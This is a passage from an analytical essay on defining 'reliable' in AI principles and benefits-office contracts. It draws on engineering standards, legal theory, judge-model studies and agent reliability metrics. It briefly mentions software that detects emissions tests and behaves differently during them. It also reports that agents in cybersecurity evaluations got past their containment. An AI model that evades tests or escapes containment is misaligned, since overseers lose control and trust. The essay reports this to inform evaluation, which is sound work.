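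The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Out of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, OpenAI's o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. One answer gave a parent a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with factual accuracy. The text both judges were given doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate.

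In a sample of 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models had differed strongly, all five answers passed under the specification in 17.9% of cases. One such request asked for instructions for building self-defence tools. Every model declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternative. A specification may reasonably permit several answers, so the percentage isn't a count of drafting errors. But very different conduct can pass under a document far more detailed than any list of AI principles, which can make a breach hard to show.

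An undefined term can also do the reverse and make every model fail. Where the five models differed most, the judges found all five in breach or doubtful in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Some of these cases came from rules that contradict one another, and others from phrases such as "objective point of view". On a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, an answer that stressed social equity and one that stressed the market both counted as violations, and it isn't clear what a neutral answer would have been. Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

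Two follow-up papers from 2026 give drafters better ways to describe the problem. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* separates disagreement over whether a principle applies at all from disagreement over which response satisfies it. For the benefits assistant, people might dispute whether a slow reply is a matter of reliability, or agree that it is and dispute how slow is too slow. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* measures a statement's ambiguity by how much stakeholders would disagree about which concrete actions are consistent with it. To do this by hand, the office could show ten past incidents to a caseworker, a claimant and the supplier, and ask each of them which ones broke the clause.

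Detailed definitions don't remove all disagreement. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four people labelled each of 392 test conversations using the full definitions and still disagreed on some. Models also differed on a case in which a frustrated user typed a slur at an AI assistant, because the slur refers to disabled people but wasn't aimed at a disabled person. That dispute is much narrower than one about what "reliable" means, and adding a sentence to the definition could settle it.

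*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) proposes a standard for judging several rules together. A violation of any rule is a violation of the whole set, and a judge who finds no violation but is unsure about one rule should be unsure about the set. Under this standard, if an auditor applying a list like the Rome Call can't tell whether an assistant satisfies the reliability clause, they can still find a breach of another principle, but they can't certify that the assistant complies with the Call as a whole.

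### Developers and a code of ethics

Most readers of AI principles are people, and people may behave differently from models. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer and responded to eleven short scenarios, each with two possible actions and the option of being unsure. About half of them learned that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code. The rest learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

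The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly in any scenario, among students or among professionals. With so few participants, however, the study could have missed moderate effects. In a scenario about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students with the code chose the first action, compared with 15 of the 34 without it, and even that gap was not statistically significant. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, while others found no effect. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), a critique of AI guidelines, later cited the experiment as showing that codes have almost no effect on technology professionals, but a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions cannot establish that.

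The control group had also received a principle, "strong ethical standards", without a definition. The experiment therefore compared an undefined phrase with a full code and detected no difference, which counts against the idea that a better text changes behaviour by itself. One possible explanation is that the ACM's code is open-ended too. According to Communications of the ACM, the code's revisers replaced the phrase "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because they wanted the code to guide deliberation, not to be a rigid set of rules. Another is that people decide such questions by habit, whatever text they are given. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

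One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and lowered pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build the test-evading software, and those who didn't mention it were more willing to (*p* = 0.013). This incidental finding is encouraging and fits the advice to describe a system that would break a principle. It doesn't prove that the example changed anyone's mind, because students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

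None of the research tests a circular reliability clause directly. ERISA's definition was circular, but it concerned employment. The rules given to models were vague or conflicting rather than circular, and the code that developers read had plenty of content. It is still reasonable to infer that readers with no definition will supply one, since courts and models both did so when the wording was more informative than "reliably". Readers may also usually choose a meaning they already satisfy, but this is only a plausible guess about incentives. Researchers could test it at little expense by asking some engineers to write a test plan for "the assistant must work reliably" and others to write one for a defined version, and comparing the plans with the tests their companies already run.

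### The case for open wording

Drafters often leave terms open on purpose, and legal theorists have given good reasons for this. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) explains how people who disagree deeply can still make law together. They may agree on a result but not on the theory behind it, or agree on an abstract provision, as the drafters of constitutions often do, while leaving open what it requires in particular cases. Sunstein and colleagues describe the same advantage in legislation, where drafters who prefer different readings of a text can all vote for it.

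The Rome Call's sponsors ranged from a Vatican academy to technology companies, and insisting on exact definitions might have left them with fewer signatures or no document. Even a vague commitment has some use, because an engineer who wants more testing can point to the company's signature. But this argument for leaving terms undefined is stronger for "fairness" than for "reliability". People disagree about fairness because they hold different values, and negotiation might never resolve that. A church and a software company seem to have less reason to disagree about the definition of reliability.

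H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), gave a reason that applies even when everybody agrees. Legislators can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but people don't have to weigh a child's enjoyment against the peace of the park until someone brings an electric toy car. He called this feature of general words "open texture". Fixing the meaning in advance would mean deciding such cases without knowing what they involve.

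This argument is stronger for AI because the technology changes so quickly. Suppose the benefits office defines reliability by the accuracy of answers to questions that claimants type in. A year later, claimants' own AI agents start sending the assistant hundreds of partial questions each to find the most favourable way of presenting a claim. The definition wouldn't cover this, but an open term would at least let the office say that the assistant ought to cope. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly says that a constitution a company writes for a model is, "in principle", more robust to novel circumstances if it favours judgment over rules.

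There is also some experimental support. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models either a detailed constitution or a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. Although the single principle was vague, the model given it was fairly well aligned and detected harmful material better than a model trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave finer control over particular kinds of behaviour. The general principle presumably worked because language models learn much about what people consider good from their training text.

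Hart's argument and this experiment both concern terms with a settled core. Everyone accepts that an ordinary car is a vehicle, so people argue only about marginal cases. "Reliable" has no such core when it describes software, so people disagree even about basic cases, such as whether a prompt but wrong answer counts as reliable.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) turns the choice into a question of cost. In his terms, a rule is a law whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a standard is one whose content an adjudicator settles afterwards, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed. Rules cost more to write. Standards cost more to apply, because everyone affected has to predict what the adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator then has to work it out. In simplified form, a rule is cheaper over *n* cases when

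*n* × (*c*ₛ − *c*ᵣ) > *F*ᵣ − *F*ₛ

where *F* is the cost of writing the rule (*r*) or the standard (*s*) and *c* is the cost of applying it once. Suppose the benefits office needs 40 working days to define "reliable" and 2 to leave it as a standard, and that a dispute takes 1 day to settle under the definition and 3 under the standard. The definition then pays for itself once there are more than 19 disputes. An assistant that handles thousands of similar claims will soon pass that number. A standard makes more sense for rare and varied events, such as a flood that closes half the region's offices.

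### Who fills in the meaning

According to Kaplow, rules and standards both get content, but at different times. A standard gets its content later, so it depends on someone to supply it. A circular clause in a voluntary declaration starts without content and has nobody to supply it later, so the usual defence of standards doesn't cover it.

American law has several ways to settle what an undefined term means, as He and colleagues explain. Agencies issue regulations and guidance that make a broad statute precise, and legislatures amend wording that has caused trouble. Courts follow their earlier decisions, so each ruling on a standard makes the next case more predictable. Courts can also strike down a vague law instead of interpreting it, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies, because people couldn't know what it forbade. Although He and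 colleagues don't object to ambiguity as such, they consider it especially risky in constitutional AI, which has no comparable institutions to guard against misinterpretation.

Better tools for interpretation would not replace these institutions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that AI methods for estimating the ordinary meaning of legal terms could also help interpret key terms in AI safety specifications. Such a method might show how often people use "reliable" to mean "correct", but the supplier with good server records would still have no duty to accept the result.

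The Rome Call doesn't name anyone to interpret it. AI and Faith also points out that the Call has no accountability clause and states no consequences for a signatory that violates a principle, so the Call provides no way to settle a dispute over the word "reliable". A company that signs could have one of its own officers interpret the word, or could adopt a technical standard, but another signatory could interpret it differently.

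The benefits office is better placed, because a court could eventually interpret its contract. The office could avoid much of the cost and delay of going to court by naming an interpreter in the contract, such as a panel of two experienced caseworkers and an outside engineer. The supplier would agree to be bound by the panel's decisions, which the panel would publish with reasons. The panel might first rule that wrongly refusing a claim counts as a reliability failure even if the service never went down. The supplier would then know what to test, but the claimants whose refusals led to the ruling would already have gone without their money.

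## Reliability as correct performance and as freedom from crashes

A panel that had to interpret the benefits office's contract could borrow a meaning for "reliable" from engineering. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment and publishes an online vocabulary, Electropedia. Its entry *reliability* (2015) gives the classical definition, the "ability to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and under given conditions. This can describe correct performance or freedom from crashes, depending on the requirements. An assistant that often gives wrong decisions is unreliable if the contract requires right ones, but it counts as reliable if the contract only requires it to respond.

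### The classical definition, phrase by phrase

SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, defines reliability similarly, but as a probability, which suits software that will always make some mistakes. Anyone who uses the definition must state the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale.

Like "as intended", "as required" relies on a standard defined elsewhere. The office can supply that standard by writing down what it requires, for example that the assistant reach the decision the benefit rules give. It can do this because the assistant has one job, whereas a general-purpose model has no list of required functions.

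Electropedia defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". With that substituted for "failure", a reliable assistant is one that can perform as required without losing its ability to perform as required. "Without failure" therefore adds only that the ability must last. Both halves of the definition depend on the same written requirement, and without that requirement the definition is circular.

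The word "loss" also fits software poorly. An assistant that has miscounted irregular earnings since its first day never had the ability to count them correctly, so it cannot have lost it. Electropedia's *failure* (2020), from the vocabulary's part on lighting, defines failure as the termination of an ability and notes that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. A definition from IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, fits the assistant better. As the OPC Foundation reproduces it, failure also includes operation "in any way other than as required", so each miscounted claim is a failure whether or not the assistant ever counted correctly.

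Electropedia allows the time interval to be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and advises always stating the unit. The office could count claims and make a promise about the next 1,000, which would mean the same in any season. A promise of a month without failure is easy to keep in a month when few people apply.

The "given conditions" include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. For the assistant, these might be how many people use it at once, which languages they write in, and whether the earnings database is working. Maintenance matters because if benefit rates change every April and nobody updates the assistant, its answers will become wrong in April even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

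### Failure rates and their limits

Engineers often express reliability as a function of time. If an item fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs until time *t* without failing is

*R*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*)

NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the American standards institute's engineering handbook, calls the exponential model the simplest of all life distribution models. It assumes a constant failure rate, λ, so the mean time to failure is 1/λ. Suppose the assistant crashes on average once in 500 hours, so that λ is 0.002 per hour. Its chance of getting through a 40-hour week without a crash is exp(−0.08), or about 92%. The chance is the same next week, because the failure rate doesn't depend on how long the assistant has already run.

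Software doesn't fit this assumption well. It fails when an input reaches a fault in it, and programmers repair the faults they find and sometimes introduce new ones. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Reliability*, an encyclopedia entry on AI, explain that models of software reliability therefore let the failure rate vary with time, and that researchers have produced over 200 such models since the early 1970s. The general formula replaces λ*t* with the accumulated rate:

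*R*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *z*(*x*) d*x*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the hazard rate, the rate of failure at time *x* for an item that has not failed before then. An AI system's hazard rate can change suddenly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that evidence from one configuration may no longer be valid after a change of model, prompt, tool or workflow, so the supplier has to retest the affected parts.

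Failures can also come in clusters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on Californian roads. If the events had occurred independently around a smooth trend, a ratio measuring their scatter would have been close to 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Waymo seemed to be improving slightly, but once the analysis allowed for the extra scatter, its trend was indistinguishable from no change. An office that saw fewer crashes in the month after an update could likewise conclude too soon that the update had helped.

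Researchers have had a similar argument about AI agents. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete 80% of tasks lasting about 20 minutes. He later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis found that a falling failure rate fit the data better. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates across different tasks can't show whether the risk falls during a task, because a mix of tasks with different constant risks would produce the same pattern.

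The same mixture would mislead the benefits office, because a single failure rate doesn't show whether errors fall on the same people. Suppose 1,000 people claim every month, and 100 of them have irregular earnings. The assistant gets 80% of their claims wrong and everyone else's right, so its overall error rate is 8%. If all 1,000 claimants shared that risk equally, only about 370 would get through a year without an error. In fact about 900 would, and nearly all of the other 100 would have had an error by the third month. The share of claimants meeting their first error falls from 8% in the first month to under 2% in the second, although the assistant hasn't improved.

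### Availability and crash-freedom

Instead of crash-freedom itself, suppliers more often quote availability, which in the simplest version from Reliabilityweb's *What is availability?* is

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

An assistant with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Availability doesn't show how that downtime is spread. A service that stops for one second every hour has an availability above 99.97%, but if each stop ends the current session, about half of the claimants who need 30 minutes for the form will lose their work. An office that cares about finished forms should count interrupted sessions as well as downtime.

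The IEC's concept of availability is stricter than the usual server statistic in some ways and more lenient in others. Electropedia's *up state* (2015) defines "up" as being able to perform as required, and an item can be up for some functions and down for others at the same time. Strictly, an assistant that can't handle irregular earnings is down for those claims, though its server log records only that it responded. But a lack of external resources doesn't affect the up state, so if another agency's earnings database stops working, the assistant still counts as up even though nobody can get a decision. Electropedia also allows availability calculations to exclude some time intervals, so a supplier might leave out planned maintenance. The office should therefore ask which functions, dependencies and hours the 99.9% includes.

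ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard on software quality, treats availability as only one part of reliability. According to *Reliability*, a page on a website about that family of standards, the characteristic has four parts:

- Faultlessness: performing specified functions without fault in normal operation.
- Availability: being operational and accessible when someone needs the system.
- Fault tolerance: operating as intended despite hardware or software faults.
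- Recoverability: restoring the affected data and the desired state after an interruption or failure.

Only faultlessness comes close to correct performance, and it depends on someone having specified the functions. The other three parts concern staying in service or returning to it. The standard lists functional correctness separately, under functional suitability. A supplier that offers "reliability according to ISO/IEC 25010" could therefore have good evidence for three of the four parts and very little about whether the assistant decides claims correctly.

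### What a proof about a program covers

Computer scientists make the same distinction when they prove properties of programs. One kind of proof shows that a program never has a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. Another shows full functional correctness, meaning that every output matches the specification.

Suppose the benefit rules say that a claimant's income is her average over the last three months. The assistant's programmers mistakenly divide her total earnings by the number of months in which she earned something. If a claimant has no earnings, the program divides by zero and crashes. A verification tool finds this, the programmers add a special case, and the tool can now prove that no division by zero will occur. Another claimant earned 900 in one month and nothing in the other two. Her average under the rules is 300, but the program calculates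 900 and wrongly refuses her claim, even though the proof is sound.

Logicians write a claim about a program as {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, which means that if condition *P* holds before program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then condition *Q* holds afterwards. To prove functional correctness, someone has to supply a *Q* that describes the right result, here the three-month average. Proving the absence of run-time errors does not require this, because the rules of the programming language already determine which operations are errors. Freedom from crashes is much easier to promise partly because its definition is nearly the same for every program, while correct performance needs a new specification for each task.

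Full proofs also take a lot of work. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of code in the core of an operating system matched their specification, which took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues note that people use formal methods when they need extremely high reliability, as in autopilot software, but that some approaches don't carry over to AI because there is no clear specification. The office could have its income calculation proved correct, but it couldn't do the same for the language model that reads "I do a few shifts when my sister can take the kids" and decides which earnings to enter.

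People can still check the results without a proof. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that officials can evaluate AI systems well enough to take responsibility for them, as long as people can still understand the legislation that goes in and the policy outcomes that come out. Benefit decisions meet that condition better than most uses of AI because the rules are written down and a caseworker can work through a claim by hand, though she may have to interpret the rules and must be paid for her time.

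### Failures that people notice and failures they don't

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the most widely used vocabulary for these problems. It distinguishes a fault from the error and the failure it leads to. In the example, the fault is the line of code that divides by the wrong number, the error is the figure of 900 inside the program, and the failure is the refusal the claimant receives. The fault may stay dormant for months, until someone with irregular earnings applies.

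Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and availability as "readiness for correct service". Since both require the service to be correct, an outage in their sense includes any period in which a system delivers wrong results, even if it never stops responding. They sort failures first by what goes wrong:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example from the assistant | Who will probably notice |
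|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The information is wrong | It refuses a claimant who qualifies | Perhaps nobody |
| Timing | The service comes too early or too late | It files the form a day after the deadline | The claimant, when the office rejects the form |
| Halt | The service stops | The page freezes | Everyone using it |
| Erratic | The service continues, but both its content and its timing are wrong | It sends fragments of unrelated answers at odd moments | The claimant, at once |

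The taxonomy also calls a failure "signalled" if the system warns its users and "unsignalled" if it doesn't. A drafter should be careful with the phrase "silent failure", which in this taxonomy means that the system delivers no service at all. Many people would use it for a wrong answer that arrives without warning.

Suppose the office receives 20,000 claims a year, spread evenly over day and night. With 99.9% availability, about 20 of them coincide with an outage. Those claimants see an error page, and most can try again the next day. If 8% of the assistant's answers are wrong, it fails about 1,600 claimants a year. A wrong refusal looks like a right one, and the claimant has no second answer to compare it with. She may appeal, but she may also assume that the answer is correct. Someone who receives too much money has even less reason to report the error. The number of complaints is therefore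 a poor estimate of the number of errors.

An engineer can turn some unsignalled failures into signalled ones by having the assistant pass doubtful claims to a caseworker. Pan and colleagues would count this as reliable behaviour when the assistant detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. But some referrals will be false alarms, which take up caseworkers' time with claims the assistant would have decided correctly. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. For benefit claims, halting is usually the better way to fail, unless the halt lasts beyond a deadline.

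A system can do everything its specification requires and still fail. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, which the specification may describe badly. People may then recognise the failure only from its consequences, and Avižienis and colleagues admit that failures can be "subjective and disputable". If the office's specification leaves out a rule protecting carers, the assistant can refuse carers while following the specification exactly. Defining "reliable" as correct performance therefore works only as well as the specification that sets the standard.

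### Policies that assume the system works

Wrong decisions about benefits have done serious damage. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe a system in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Idaho, a formula cut the assistance of people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the formula worked, it was told that this was a trade secret. A court-ordered disclosure showed that the formula's makers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of errors and implausible data. People had noticed the cuts but couldn't tell whether they were mistakes, and the officials who heard appeals thought they had no authority to question the result. An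 uptime figure would not have revealed the damage in either case, because it came from the results the systems delivered.

Raji and colleagues argue that AI policy mostly takes for granted that systems work. Ethical guidelines address malicious use, bias and lack of public trust, but they rarely mention that a product may not do what its seller claims. They cite the OECD's AI principles, which include "robustness" but no explicit expectation of basic performance. The Rome Call's reliability principle is a partial exception because it raises the subject, but someone who already assumes that AI works could sign it without realizing that this needs to be checked.

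"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" considers three definitions of "functionality" and finds problems with each. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Living up to the seller's claims is incomplete because the seller may have claimed too little to solve the buyer's problem. Meeting stakeholders' expectations is too broad, since people also expect fairness and privacy. The paper instead uses 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 to sort failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication, such as exaggerated claims. A drafter who can't define "reliable" in one sentence could similarly list the failures that the clause rules out.

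The cases came from a database that journalism professionals helped to build, so they show which failures occur but not how often. Not all policymakers shared the assumption, either. Raji and colleagues credit American guidelines for medical software and the draft EU AI Act with some attention to performance. But their practical argument doesn't depend on how common failures are. Once people ask whether a product works, ordinary consumer law becomes relevant, including rules against misleading claims and, for goods in American law, an implied warranty of fitness for the buyer's known purpose. Buyers can also write performance requirements into procurement.

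Later work supports the main point but gives a more mixed picture of the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that companies have deployed them much more widely as a result. It adds that better training and access to tools usually don't eliminate failures, and that agents are a particular concern because they can do harm before a person steps in. Wider use can also increase the total number of failures even as the error rate falls. If the benefits assistant's error rate fell from 8% to 4% while the number of claims it handled tripled, it would fail more people than before. In comments published in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant expected brittleness and invented answers to continue, while another expected better testing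 to make most of the harms less severe.

One argument in the 2022 paper has held up poorly. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" because a system has to work before it can work too well. Pan and colleagues now cite cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or affected real systems. Such an agent works very well in one sense, but it is unreliable if it was required to stay inside the test.

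### What each meaning suits, and what it costs to check

Availability is a sensible meaning of "reliable" when interruption is the main danger. Avižienis and colleagues trace one official definition of dependability, centred on availability, to the international telephone organisation, whose member companies worried most about whether lines were working. In the benefits office, availability would suit the page for booking appointments, where a mistake is obvious and easy to correct. Correct performance is a better meaning for the decision on a claim, because people act on the answer and few can check it.

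Availability is easy to check, because a small program can send the assistant a request every minute and record whether a response arrives. Very high availability targets, however, are expensive to meet. The first specification for a new American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 relaxed this to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the system as an example of how unjustifiably high requirements can raise costs. The project eventually failed at a cost of $1.5 billion, though the unrealistic outage limit may not have been the main cause.

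Correctness costs more to check than uptime. If two caseworkers each decide 500 past claims and need 20 minutes for each, the office pays for about 330 hours of skilled work before anyone discusses the claims on which they disagree. It has to repeat at least part of the exercise when the model or the benefit rules change. This expense is a strong incentive to report uptime instead. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general form of the resulting mistake, in which a company measures something consistently and reports it accurately, but the figure doesn't support the claim that people draw from it. A supplier can truthfully report 99.95% uptime while the office sends out 80 wrong decisions in every 1,000.

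The assistant could also crash whenever someone enters irregular earnings but decide all other claims correctly. If the supplier measures accuracy on completed claims, the result is 100%, because the sample leaves out the 100 in every 1,000 claimants who have irregular earnings. Fixing the crash could lower the score, since the assistant would then have to decide the hardest claims. The office can prevent this by measuring correct decisions as a share of all claims started.

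## Reliability as consistent behaviour

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether the benefits assistant would decide the same claim the same way tomorrow. People who design exams and psychological tests call a measure "reliable" if repeating it gives the same result. By this definition, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is as reliable as one that is always right.

### Repeatability in testing theory

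Classical test theory, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), divides an observed score *X* into a true score *T* and a random error *E*. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores:

reliability = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

A person's true score is the average she would get if she could take the test over and over without learning or tiring. The word "true" is misleading because an error that recurs every time is included in that average.

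Suppose the benefits assistant estimates monthly earnings. Claimants' earnings have a standard deviation of 400, and the random error in the estimates has a standard deviation of 200. The reliability is 160,000 / (160,000 + 40,000), or 0.8. If a fault then added 150 to every estimate, some claimants would wrongly lose their benefit, but the reliability would still be 0.8, because adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change the variances.

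The coefficient also depends on the group tested. Among claimants whose earnings have a standard deviation of only 200, the same assistant with the same random errors has a reliability of 0.5. A supplier who quotes such a figure should therefore say which claimants it comes from.

Test designers use a separate word, validity, for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because the correlation between a test's scores and anything else can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, that limit is about 0.71. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, though. An assistant that approved claims according to the claimant's month of birth would be perfectly repeatable but useless for judging whether the claims were sound.

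The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for information security standards, defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", and Electropedia repeats this for the Internet of Things. An assistant that miscounts irregular earnings the same way every time is consistent, but it fails this definition because the office didn't intend the miscounting. One that counts them correctly four times out of five also fails, because it usually does what the office intends but not consistently. Requiring both qualities is better than requiring only one, although "intended" still depends on somebody writing the intentions down. Electropedia also contains the classical engineering definition, so a drafter who consults only that vocabulary still has to choose between the two.

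### Validity and reliability in *Daubert*

The US Supreme Court faced this choice in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children and their parents claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused the children's birth defects, and the Court had to decide when a judge may let a jury hear scientific experts. It held that the evidence must be relevant and reliable.

In footnote 9, Justice Harry Blackmun noted that scientists distinguish validity, which is whether a principle supports what it purports to show, from reliability, which is whether applying the principle produces consistent results. He quoted a commentator's remark that the difference may be very small. The Court used "reliable" to mean trustworthy, which it called "evidentiary reliability". For scientific evidence, this would rest on scientific validity.

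"Reliable" in American evidence law is therefore closer to what test designers call "valid". If a laboratory method returns the same wrong answer every time, a test designer would call it reliable, but a judge should exclude it as unreliable. The footnote is also a good model for drafters because it sets out the competing senses in a few lines and specifies which one applies.

The choice may soon matter for AI evidence in US federal courts. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses, requires "reliable principles and methods". A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. As of October 2026 it is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could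 not take effect before December 2027. If Rule 707 were adopted, a party relying on the benefits assistant's output in a federal court would have to show more than that the assistant gives the same answer every time.

### Twelve metrics for AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the most detailed attempt so far to measure the reliability of AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give consistency a larger role. They found four recurring concerns in how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They propose twelve metrics as a working way to measure reliability, without claiming to redefine it. They also try to keep the metrics independent of accuracy, which they treat as a matter of capability. This makes their use of "reliability" closer to the test designer's than to the Supreme Court's.

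Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, for example with the correct flight cancelled. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

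Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agent's tools, or changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

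The table shows the ten metrics for consistency, robustness and predictability, each scored from 0 to 1. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton University team's online dashboard.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of one task | 0.55–0.87 |
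| Consistency | Types of action | How often each type of action occurs in different runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in different runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities in different runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults and normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with reformatted data and normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
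| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on paraphrases and on the original wording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence in tasks that succeeded and in tasks that failed | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |

The other two metrics, compliance and harm severity, measure safety. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

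### The formula for outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the everyday meaning of the word. For *T* tasks, where *p*ₜ is the agent's success rate on task *t*, it is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Three versions of the benefits assistant illustrate which behaviour scores well on this measure. The last column is the chance that the assistant answers a question correctly eight times in a row, averaged over all questions and assuming independent attempts.

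| Assistant | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 1 | 0% |

An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish the first two assistants. Rabanser and colleagues consider the first kind far more manageable, because it fails on the same questions every time and someone can find them. The office could send those questions to a caseworker. Until it does, though, the first assistant is worse for claimants who have those questions, because trying again never helps them.

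The last column is a version of pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Researchers also report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one succeeds, which is almost exactly 100% for the second assistant with eight attempts. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. A claimant gets one decision and can't tell whether it was a good attempt, so the office needs pass^*k*. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting success on all *k* attempts, because an average measures only capability.

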